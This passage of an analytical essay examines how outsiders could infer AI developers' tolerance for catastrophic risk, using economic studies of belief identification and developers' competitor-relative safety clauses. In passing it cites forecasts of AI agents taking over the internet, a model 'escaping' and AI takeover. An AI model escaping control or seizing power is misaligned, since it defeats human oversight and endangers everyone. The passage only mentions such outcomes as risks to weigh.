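A decision-maker can also have a limit on risk that its later choices don't reveal. *Paying for Permanence* (Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) studied 110 sites in Superfund, the EPA's program for cleaning up hazardous waste. At each site, the EPA first had to treat enough soil to reduce the risk of death to no more than 1 in 10,000, regardless of cost. When it then chose a treatment method, it could weigh cost against permanence. Incinerating contaminated soil is permanent but much more expensive than covering it, which works only as long as the cover lasts. At larger sites, the EPA seemed willing to pay up to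 $40 million extra for incineration.

Someone who saw only the choice of treatment would find a trade-off between cost and permanence but miss the ceiling, because all the options were already within it. Similarly, an AI developer might privately reject any plan above a certain level of risk, then weigh speed against extra safeguards among the remaining plans. Outsiders who saw only the second decision would conclude that the developer had no fixed limit on risk.

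### Political pressure and bias

A legal ceiling still leaves regulators free to aim for a lower risk. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, examined the risk levels that regulators aimed for at 130 hazardous waste sites. Political factors and biased perceptions of risk largely explained these targets. The regulators showed signs of anchoring (staying too close to an initial figure) and of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They also failed to distinguish risks to people who already lived near a site from risks to people who might hypothetically be exposed.

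*How costly is "clean"?* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1999), a related study of 150 sites, found that most cleanups would prevent fewer than 0.1 cancer cases and cost more than $100 million per case prevented. It also noted that local groups had a reason to lobby for expensive cleanups, because other taxpayers paid most of the bill. The spending therefore might not show that regulators had an extremely low tolerance for cancer risk.

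People seem to spend less when the money is their own. Hamilton and Viscusi studied house prices near hazardous waste sites in Grand Rapids, Michigan, according to a book review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank. Houses closer to the sites were cheaper, and the size of the discount implied that buyers valued a statistical life at about $5 million. A "statistical life" means one expected death spread over many people, such as a 1 in 1,000 risk to each of 1,000 people.

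An AI developer, by contrast, bears the losses from its own delays, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Its decisions would show how much risk it accepts under these incentives, which may be more than its managers would accept if they bore all the danger themselves.

### What an estimate for an AI developer would need

Van Houtven and Cropper got further than Starr largely because they knew what the decision-maker had estimated at the time. Asking for the estimate afterward is a poor substitute. In experiments that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who learned that an event had happened saw it as inevitable and overestimated how well they could have predicted it. If an interviewer now asked OpenAI's staff how risky their training had seemed before the Hugging Face breach, they would probably give a higher figure than they would have given then.

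For AI developers, the closest equivalent to the EPA's estimates is Anthropic's series of risk reports. But a report on a deployed model doesn't show how the company judged the options it rejected. For each Superfund site, the EPA listed the cleanup methods it had considered and their costs, so researchers could compare the method it chose with the ones it rejected.

AI developers also make fewer comparable decisions. The EPA could judge all 31 asbestos products by the same two measures, cancer cases and dollars. Each new AI model differs from the last in its capabilities and safeguards, and the competition has usually changed too. Ten releases by one company would therefore provide much less information about risk tolerance than ten decisions about asbestos products.

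| What an estimate needs | What earlier researchers had | What outsiders have for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker's own risk estimates from the time | The EPA's estimates of cancer cases. Starr had only accident records. | A few published estimates, mainly for deployed models |
| The options it considered, including those it rejected | Every asbestos product under review and the cleanup methods considered at each Superfund site | Mostly just the option the company chose |
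| The cost of each option | The EPA's estimates of the cost of each ban or cleanup | No full estimates of what the company expected to lose by waiting |
| The risk it expected if it decided the other way | The EPA's assumption that substitutes for asbestos were harmless | General statements about rivals, but rarely a probability |
| Many similar decisions that went both ways | 21 asbestos products banned and 10 allowed, and 96 of 245 pesticide uses banned | Mostly releases, with a few pauses, under changing conditions |
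| Information about outside pressure | The date of the 1987 court ruling and data on local politics | Laws and published policies, but little about pressure from investors, customers or staff |

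## Separating tolerance from the developer's private risk estimate

Without a record like the EPA's, an outsider often has to infer both a developer's risk estimate and its risk tolerance from the same few decisions. A simple decision rule shows why this is hard.

### The go-ahead rule

Suppose a developer can either release a model or hold it back. If it releases the model and all goes well, it gains G compared with holding back. If there is a catastrophe, it loses L. With a perceived risk of p, the expected benefit of releasing the model is:

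(1 - p) × G - p × L

This is positive when:

p < G/(G + L)

The developer goes ahead whenever its perceived risk is below G/(G + L), so that fraction is its risk tolerance. In Trammell's model, G = C and L = k, which gives the tolerance of C/(C + k) from earlier.

G and L cover everything the developer cares about, not only money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He thinks that not building AI would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He does not say how many times larger the loss would be than the gain.

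Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, are considering whether to release the same model. Alder thinks the risk of catastrophe is 2% and considers a catastrophe 49 times as bad as a successful release is good, so its tolerance is 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. Birch thinks the risk is 20% but considers a catastrophe only 4 times as bad as a successful release is good, so its tolerance is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Both companies are indifferent between releasing the model and holding it back, even though Birch would accept ten times as much risk.

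Watching the two companies for longer may not help. Both will release the model if the gain from releasing it rises by a tenth, and hold back if the gain falls by a tenth. They will even respond in the same way to a safety technique that halves each company's estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

Alder and Birch could act differently if something added the same number of percentage points to both their risk estimates. Suppose engineers find a flaw that adds one point, and the gain from release rises by a tenth. Alder now estimates the risk at 3% and would accept 2.2%, so it holds back. Birch estimates the risk at 21% and would accept 21.6%, so it releases. But an observer could learn from this only by knowing that each company thought the flaw added one point, which is also a private belief.

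### Why almost any belief can fit

Economists have known about this problem since at least 1961. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets it out in general form. A "state" is one way the world could turn out, such as "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe". A person gives each state s a probability p(s), and u_s measures how much an outcome is worth to them in that state. The utility is "state-dependent", which means that the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another. The person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all states of:

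p(s) × u_s

Suppose an observer wrongly believes that the probabilities are q(s). The observer can make up for the mistake by using different utilities, v_s:

v_s = (p(s)/q(s)) × u_s

Multiplying both sides by q(s) gives:

q(s) × v_s = p(s) × u_s

Every term in the sum is the same as before, so each option's expected utility is unchanged. The observer's mistaken account therefore predicts every choice correctly, even if the observer sees the person choose between all possible options. This requires only that both sets of probabilities give every state a nonzero chance.

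Birch is Alder with utilities rescaled to fit a higher estimate of the risk. Alder assigns a 2% probability to catastrophe, with a utility of 1 for success and -49 for catastrophe. An observer can raise that probability to 20% without changing the expected utility by multiplying the utility of catastrophe by 0.02/0.20, which gives -4.9, and the utility of success by 0.98/0.80, which gives 1.225. Catastrophe is then 4 times as bad as success is good. The observer could do the same for a probability of 0.1% or 60%.

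Economists usually get around this by assuming that money is worth the same in every state. Tsakas gives an example in which that is implausible. A man is paralyzed by a neurological disease and may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think there is a 10% chance that he won't recover. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If money would be worth three times as much to her in that case, her indifference implies that she thinks there is a 25% chance he won't recover.

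Leonard Savage, whose work underlies the standard theory of subjective probability, admitted that the problem was serious but was willing to live with it until "something better comes along".

### Why bets don't work for the worst catastrophes

The worst catastrophes pose an extreme version of the wife's problem, because money would be worth nothing afterwards. Suppose an AI company's manager could pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 million if AI kills everyone. She would refuse whether she thought the chance was 2%, 20% or 90%, since nobody would be left to spend the winnings.

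A loan works slightly better. She could borrow $1,000 today, spend it, and repay the lender in a year if everyone is still alive. Ignoring ordinary interest, she would break even by promising to repay about $1,020 if she thought the chance of extinction that year was 2%, and $1,250 if she thought it was 20%. But someone short of cash might promise $1,250 without worrying about AI.

Bets could be more informative about smaller catastrophes. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reports Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Money would still be useful after such an attack, so the price a company would pay for insurance against it might be evidence of the company's beliefs. But a company that expected the attack to bankrupt it would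 have little use for a payout, and might refuse the insurance even if it thought the attack was likely.

### How different motives lead to the same choice

In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski shows how easily an observer can mistake a belief for a preference. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people like fairness.

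Manski worked out what a selfish proposer and a fair-minded one would each offer, given three different beliefs about the other player. The selfish proposer cares only about their own payoff, and the fair-minded one cares equally about both. With $100 to share, they would offer:

| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer's offer | Fair-minded proposer's offer |
|---|---|---|
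| Rises from 50% for an offer of $0 to 100% for $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of $0 to 100% for $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of $0 to 100% for $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, but two of those four are selfish and offer it only because they fear a refusal. The offer alone therefore doesn't show whether a proposer is generous. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is ambiguous in the same way, since either a low tolerance for risk or a high private estimate of the risk could explain it.

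Manski concluded that research on decisions under uncertainty "cannot prosper on choice data alone". He wanted economists to ask people for their probabilities as well.

### Misjudging a risk or overweighting it

People also don't always act on the probabilities they believe. In experiments, someone who knows that an event has a 3% chance may behave as if the chance were 7%, which economists call "probability weighting". Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people the true chance, so someone who acts as if it were 7% may actually believe it is 7%.

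*Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) shows that the two explanations are "indistinguishable" in most data on insurance and gambling, where a single event either happens or doesn't. A decision to release an AI model has the same form if the observer considers only whether a catastrophe follows.

Two developers with the same G/(G + L) can have different risk tolerances if they weigh risk differently. Suppose the ratio is 7% for both. One thinks the risk is 7% and takes that figure at face value, so its tolerance is 7%. The other thinks the risk is 3% but treats it as 7%, so the highest perceived risk it would accept is 3%. Both are indifferent between going ahead and holding back.

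Barseghyan and colleagues found a way to distinguish probability weighting from misjudged risks when people insure against two different losses. In the usual theory of probability weighting, the weight on a loss depends on whether it is the larger of the two. This gives people who weight probabilities, but not people who only misjudge the risks, a reason to choose equal deductibles (the part of each loss they pay themselves). In a simulation of 5,000 customers, the correlation between the two deductibles was 0.70 with probability weighting and 0.05 with misjudged risks. To use this method on AI developers, an outsider would need many comparable decisions about several kinds of catastrophe, with the worst kind differing between options.

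A wider choice of options can also separate beliefs from preferences. In *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (2018), Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues explain that a choice between one insurance policy and no insurance is consistent with many combinations of risk aversion and belief, from a cautious customer who thinks a loss is unlikely to a bold one who thinks it is likely. Adding a policy with a different deductible can narrow these to a single combination, provided that prices vary enough. A customer who overestimates the risk but isn't averse to it is willing to pay exactly twice as much for full coverage as for half. A risk-averse customer is willing to pay less than twice as much, because removing the first half of a possible loss matters more than removing the rest.

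Similarly, outsiders could learn more from a developer that chose between a general release, a release to a few customers and no release than from one that had only two options. But the method requires researchers to know the size of the loss and the price of each policy. It also assumes that utility depends on wealth in the same way whether or not the loss happens, and that assumption fails in a catastrophe.

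### Assuming that developers are right about the risk

The usual solution is to assume "rational expectations", meaning that people know the true probabilities. Researchers can then use the true probabilities in place of the perceived ones. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, describe this as the most common assumption in models of how people work and save.

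Manski thinks researchers' assumptions about how people form expectations are often extremely implausible. Students who try to predict how much a degree will raise their earnings face the same problem as labor economists, who have studied the question for years and still disagree. A wrong assumption can also badly mislead researchers. If students ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, but researchers assume they consider it, the researchers may wrongly conclude that students don't care about money.

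AI experts disagree even more than labor economists. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. An observer who assumes that a developer knows the true risk is attributing their own estimate to the developer, as the man on the bridge did when he thought the driver was reckless.

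### Using the probabilities that leaders state

Another approach is to rely on what developers say about the risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, collected statements by leaders of AI companies up to November 2025. None of the statements it lists from 2025 includes a probability of catastrophe. For example, Amodei spoke of possible threats to the lives of millions of people, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable".

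The statements in circulation in 2026 are more specific, but they cover different events and periods:

- **Elon Musk,** who founded xAI, gave a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad", with no period. The estimate dates from 2024, but Shontell (2026) repeated the range in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*.
- **Dario Amodei** has estimated a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, also with no period. Scribner and Shontell both cited this in September 2026 without saying when he first gave it.
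- **Sam Altman** said in July 2026 that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "very low". He refused to give a number or even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).
- **Evan Hubinger,** who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.
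- **Paul Christiano,** a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November 2026 that there was "maybe" a 20% chance of AI disrupting people's normal lives within a year. He meant that they would be dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*. He also gave roughly even odds of an AI takeover if developers built AI as quickly as they could.

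Christiano's 20% is not necessarily more pessimistic than Hubinger's 10%, because it includes outcomes in which people survive. Such details are also easily lost when estimates are repeated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes Hubinger's estimate as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Wilkins applies Christiano's even odds to "the next year or so", although the quoted remark gives no time frame and covers only the fastest possible development.

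Even a precise statement is hard to use, because it usually covers all AI development and not one company's decision. Suppose Anthropic's managers agreed with Hubinger, put the risk over the decade at exactly 10%, and thought all of it would come from 40 equally risky releases of their own. Each release would carry a risk of about 0.26%. An observer who concluded that the company accepted a 10% risk with each release would overestimate it by a factor of almost 40. Hubinger and Christiano were also speaking for themselves, and the people who approve a release may have different estimates.

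Estimates also go out of date. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and he called for slower progress. An observer who combined this with an older estimate of 10–25% might conclude that he had become less tolerant of risk, when he may only have raised his estimate of the risk.

Shendruk's main objection is that no data supports these numbers. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who himself puts the chance of doom at 10–20%, says that anyone estimating such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". This is a good reason not to treat the numbers as the actual risk, but it matters less for measuring risk tolerance, because a manager can act on a gut feeling. The bigger worry is that the manager might give one number in an interview and act on another.

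Leaders' statements about tolerance are also hard to use. Altman told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable. Taken literally, this means a tolerance of zero, which would rule out knowingly adding even a "very low" risk of extinction.

### Asking when the decision is made

Researchers get better information when they ask people about their beliefs and also observe a real decision that depends on those beliefs. Fezzi, Menapace and Raffaelli did this for crop insurance in *Estimating risk preferences integrating insurance choices with subjective beliefs* and found that people overestimated the chance that a recent rare event would soon happen again. Assuming accurate beliefs could therefore bias estimates of how much people disliked risk.

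OpenAI's managers may have reacted to the Hugging Face breach in the same way. If so, an observer who assumed a smaller, accurate change in the managers' beliefs would overestimate their caution.

Koşar and O'Dea distinguish questions about events, such as the chance that a person will live to 75, from questions about the person's own choices, such as the chance that they will still be working full-time after 62. An auditor could ask an AI company's managers both kinds of question before each major decision and seal the answers until later. The auditor might ask how likely a given model is to cause a specified catastrophe within a year of its release, and whether the managers would still release it if they thought the chance was 1%, or 5%. The answers to the second question would give their tolerance directly.

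This assumes that the managers answer honestly and can predict what they would do. Koşar and O'Dea also point out that unless researchers know how people form their expectations, they have to assume that those expectations stay the same when circumstances change. For example, an auditor who knew what managers believed this year still couldn't predict how they would respond to a new safety technique without knowing how much the technique would change those beliefs.

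### Working backward from a related question

Tsakas proposes a way to find a person's belief about an event without asking them to bet on the event itself. Suppose the paralyzed man enters a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. A researcher asks her to bet on which one he got, first supposing that he recovers and then that he doesn't. Money may be worth more to her if he recovers, but once she supposes that he has, she has no reason to value it differently depending on whether he took the drug. Her bets therefore show how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug.

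Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance of a placebo at 25% if he recovered and at two-thirds if he didn't. Overall, the chance of a placebo has to be 50%. This works only if she thinks he has a 40% chance of recovering:

0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 66.7% = 50%

The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.4 × 25%, or 10%. Half of all patients get the placebo, so she must think he would have a 20% chance of recovering with it. She would have believed the same if there had been no trial.

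Tsakas calls the treatment a "proxy". The method needs a proxy that the person thinks is related to the event but doesn't care about once they know how the event turned out. In an earlier version, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), Tsakas suggests other proxies that are easier to arrange. For example, a doctor could predict that the man will recover, and the man's wife could know there is a 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions mean nothing.

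An AI company's managers could get a similar warning. Suppose an evaluator tells them that a model will enable a major cyberattack, and they know there is a 50% chance that the evaluator's test is worthless. They could bet on whether the test was sound, first supposing that the attack happens and then supposing that it doesn't. But they might care whether the test was sound even after an attack, because a court could punish them for ignoring a sound warning. And if the event were human extinction, they would have no reason to take the bet that supposes it happens seriously, since nobody could collect the winnings.

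### Checking whether an answer is too low

Sometimes it is enough to know whether a stated belief is too high or too low. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) describes a test for this. For example, a researcher asks a Democrat how likely her party is to win an election and gives her a better chance of a prize the more accurate her answer is. She may exaggerate the likelihood if she would enjoy the prize more after a victory.

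The researcher then offers her a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives her the prize and sends a donation to the Democratic campaign, while tails does neither. In the second, heads gives her only the prize and tails sends only the donation. The donation makes a Democratic victory slightly more likely. If she prefers the first toss, the prize is worth more to her after a victory, so her stated probability was too high. If she prefers the second, it was too low.

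For AI, the researcher could replace the donation with funding for a safety measure that everyone agrees would help. But a manager who wanted the best chance of enjoying a prize would always put the probability of extinction at zero, because the prize would be useless if everyone died. The test would show that her answer was too low, but not whether her real estimate was 0.1% or 30%. It also wouldn't detect a manager who gave a low figure to keep regulators away, since that motive doesn't affect which coin toss she prefers.

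### Giving a range

If none of these methods gives a single figure for perceived risk, an observer can still work with a range. Suppose a company releases one model and holds back another because of the risk. Suppose also that the gain from success and the loss from catastrophe are the same for both models, so its risk tolerance is the same too. As with the EPA's asbestos decisions, the two choices can bracket its tolerance, but only if the observer knows something about both perceived risks:

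| Perceived risk of the released model | Perceived risk of the model held back | Risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Between 1% and 5% |
| 1% | Unknown | At least 1% |
| Unknown | 5% | Below 5% |
| Between 0.1% and 4% | Between 2% and 20% | Between 0.1% and 20% |

In the last row, the observer has to use the lowest plausible figure for the release and the highest for the refusal, because the company may have thought the model it released carried only a 0.1% risk and the one it refused to release carried 20%. The range for its tolerance therefore runs from 0.1% to 20%, a factor of 200, which is wider than the range for either model's risk.

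Knowing how the two risks compare would help. If the company's internal documents showed that it considered the second model twice as risky as the first, its tolerance would have to be between one and two times the first model's risk. If that risk was between 0.1% and 4%, the company's tolerance would be between 0.1% and 8%.

Manski suggests letting people state a range of probabilities when they can't honestly give a single number. Vague answers can be useful too, if they are about the decision in question. If managers said a model carried a risk of "more than 10%" and released it anyway, their tolerance would have to be above 10%. If they held it back, we would learn nothing about their tolerance from the same answer, because they might have thought the risk was 11% or 90%. An answer of "under 1%" would set a maximum for their tolerance if they held the model back, but no useful minimum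 if they released it.

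## Allowing for what the developer thinks would happen otherwise

Even an observer who knew a developer's perceived risk exactly could badly misjudge how much risk it would accept. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation that she thinks has a 20% chance of killing her. If she thinks her illness has a 22% chance of killing her without the operation, she is choosing the safer option. Her decision can only show how she feels about the difference between the two options. A developer deciding whether to release a model also compares two futures, and it may consider both dangerous.

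### A rule with two risks

The go-ahead rule needs a small change to allow for this. As before, p is the perceived risk if the developer goes ahead. Let q be the counterfactual risk, which remains if it holds back. Give a catastrophe a value of 0. G now stands for the whole value of going ahead without a catastrophe, not only the gain over holding back, and g is the value of holding back without a catastrophe. The developer goes ahead when:

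(1 - p) × G > (1 - q) × g

Suppose p is 20%. If q is zero, 0.8G has to exceed g, so going ahead successfully must be worth over 25% more than holding back. If q is 22%, 0.8G only has to exceed 0.78g. That is true even when G equals g, meaning the developer sees no benefit in the new model and cares only about avoiding a catastrophe, because going ahead lowers the risk by 2 percentage points.

The same release, at the same perceived risk, therefore fits a developer that would accept a lot of added risk and one that would accept none. Rearranging the rule gives the developer's risk tolerance:

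1 - (1 - q) × g/G

| Counterfactual risk | Risk tolerance if G = g | Risk tolerance if G = 1.25g |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 28% |
| 22% | 22% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

If a developer becomes more pessimistic about its rivals, its tolerance rises even though its values stay the same.

Rivals can also affect g. A developer may think that a rival's system would be perfectly safe but would leave an authoritarian government in control of the technology. If the developer values that future 20% less than one in which it succeeds, then G is 1.25g, and it will accept a 20% risk even though q is zero. An observer who asked only about the chance of catastrophe would miss this reason for accepting risk.

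### "Someone less careful would do it anyway"

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The general argument has four premises:

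- A rival will build an equally capable system if the developer holds back.
- The rival's system will be more dangerous.
- The developer's own work does not make the rival go faster.
- The developer's presence improves the outcome.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 88% chance that a rival would build the system, and a 25% chance that the rival's system would then cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a q of 22%. If the rival had only a 50% chance of building it, q would be 12.5%, and going ahead at a 20% risk would add 7.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe.

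To judge whether a rival will build the system, an observer could look at its computing power and staff, and at how quickly it matched earlier models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Chinese models that anyone can download were closing the gap with American ones. It also matters when the rival would finish. If the rival needed another year, and a year of safety research cut the risk from its system from 25% to 15%, q would fall from 22% to about 13%. The developer would then be wrong to say that holding back achieved nothing, even though the rival would still build the system.

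It is harder to find out whether the rival's system would be more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind also near the top. These grades compare the companies' practices, not the chance that their models cause a catastrophe. And if Anthropic and OpenAI each think the other's next model will be more dangerous, at least one of them is mistaken.

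Statements from within AI companies suggest that developers speed each other up. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios, they acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down. Much of the pressure on each company comes from the others, so a developer that goes ahead gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Data on whether rivals spend more or release models earlier after a developer's launch would be better evidence.

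There is some evidence that a careful developer can influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic published the first safety policy of its kind in 2023, and GovAI says 11 other companies adopted similar policies, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A developer's presence could therefore make the outcome better or worse.

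Careful developers could also help by building defenses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument works only if the developer's system prevents some of the harm from the rival's. Suppose both companies build their systems, the developer's has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 22% chance, and neither affects the other. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then 0.80 × 0.78, or about 62%, so p is about 38%, not 20%. A developer that defends its release by pointing out that 20% is less than 22% should instead compare the 38% chance of a catastrophe if both systems are built with the 22% chance if only the rival's is.

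### Convenient beliefs

A company that wants to go ahead for other reasons, such as money or prestige, has an incentive to believe all four premises, and outsiders will struggle to disprove any of them. Pachocki himself warned that the need for defense must not "become an excuse for recklessness".

A convenient belief can still be sincere. If a company really believes that q, the chance of a catastrophe if it doesn't proceed, is 22%, that is the figure to use when estimating its risk tolerance, however it came to believe it. But the belief may have no effect on its decision. Suppose the company's main rival cancels its project and q falls to 5%. A company that cares only about avoiding a catastrophe would now refuse a 20% risk. If it went ahead anyway, saying another rival was now the real danger, an observer should suspect that it chose its beliefs to fit the decision. It would help if companies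 wrote down in advance what evidence would convince them that a rival was no longer a threat.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some developers have written their beliefs about rivals into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published policies took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The brief calls the extra risk from a model, compared with some baseline, "marginal risk". When the baseline is a world that already contains a competitor's model, marginal risk is close to added risk.

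OpenAI has the most detailed conditions. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms what the other developer has done
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

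This clause dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework containing it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, though the company has since been rewriting the framework.

In the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google considers competitors' models when deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that if similarly capable public models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It does not list this consideration for models that could automate AI research. But for those models, too, it may accept weaker security than it recommends if that security at least matches what similar models have.

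The other three companies used looser wording in the 2025 policies that Williams and colleagues examined. Microsoft compared its models with tools already available, including models anyone can download, and Amazon compared its models with existing tools and public research. Meta counted a model as reaching its critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading, if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would meet that test.

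Anthropic has turned its clause around. From October 2024, its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others did not match them. It now starts from a lower level and promises more only if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The July 2026 version covers three situations:

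| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay if necessary |
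| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, meaning roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress had dramatically accelerated, probably because AI was automating the research. The table also omits the case in which competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards, which is when q is likely to be highest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

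The 2026 changes are weak evidence that Anthropic became more tolerant of risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that the company was responsible for giving many people a different impression. An observer who thought the commitments were unconditional would infer a large rise in risk tolerance, when Anthropic may only have changed its expectations of its rivals.

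### How these clauses could increase the total risk

Before using such a clause, a company would have to establish that the competitor's model is dangerous enough, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues think each of these is very difficult to establish. Companies struggle to measure the capabilities of their own models, and competitors may keep their safeguards secret. Bias could also lead a company to overrate its own safeguards and underrate everyone else's.

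Even if the company judged its competitor correctly, the total risk might still rise. Suppose a terrorist wants help making a biological weapon, and an obscure model would already provide it. Weakening the safeguards on a famous model still adds risk unless the terrorist knows about the obscure one, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. Other harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping, a second could double the chance that one of them does.

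They also warn that these clauses could weaken safety standards across the industry. One careless company could set off a "race to the bottom", in which the others quickly lower their safeguards to keep up. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but a third company without such a rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards.

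Standards could also slip slowly. If ten companies in turn each decided that an extra half percentage point of risk was too small to matter, together they would add about five points, even though each could truthfully say it had accepted very little added risk.

Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have become ill anyway, so no single mine added any risk. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all the owners liable. An estimate of each owner's tolerance for added risk would miss most of what was wrong with their behavior.

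### What could reveal a developer's beliefs about its rivals

If OpenAI ever used its clause, it would have to announce that it believed a rival had a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Outsiders could then check this dated statement about the counterfactual. Anthropic's risk reports could be even more useful because, according to GovAI, they assess both overall and marginal risk. If both were probabilities, subtracting marginal risk from overall risk would give an estimate of q. When a decision to proceed partly depends on marginal risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve the report. But GovAI notes that a company with an escape clause has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't.

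A developer's conduct when it has a clear lead is harder to fake. Suppose two developers each put p at 20%. The first cares only about avoiding a catastrophe, so G equals g, while for the second G is 1.25g. With a rival close behind and q at 22%, both go ahead. If each then gains a long lead and q falls to 2%, the first stops, but the second continues because it would accept a risk of up to 21.6%.

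This test requires the observer to know that the developer believed it was ahead. Axios reports that Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws undetected for nearly two decades. Holding such a model back would be good evidence of caution if Anthropic thought no rival would soon have a similar one. If it thought rivals were only weeks behind, waiting would have improved safety less, so holding back would suggest even greater caution. A company may also delay a release for commercial reasons.

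Developers can also offer to slow down if others do. According to Lawfare, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier also did so "in a verifiable manner". Suppose a joint slowdown would reduce the risk to 5%, and that avoiding a catastrophe would then be worth g, the same as if the developer had held back alone. With p at 20%, a developer prefers the joint slowdown if 0.95g exceeds 0.8G, so G must be less than about 1.19g. If it also refuses to slow down alone when q is 22%, G must be more than 0.975g. Because G is less than about 1.19g, the developer would accept a risk of at most 16% if it had no rivals and q were zero.

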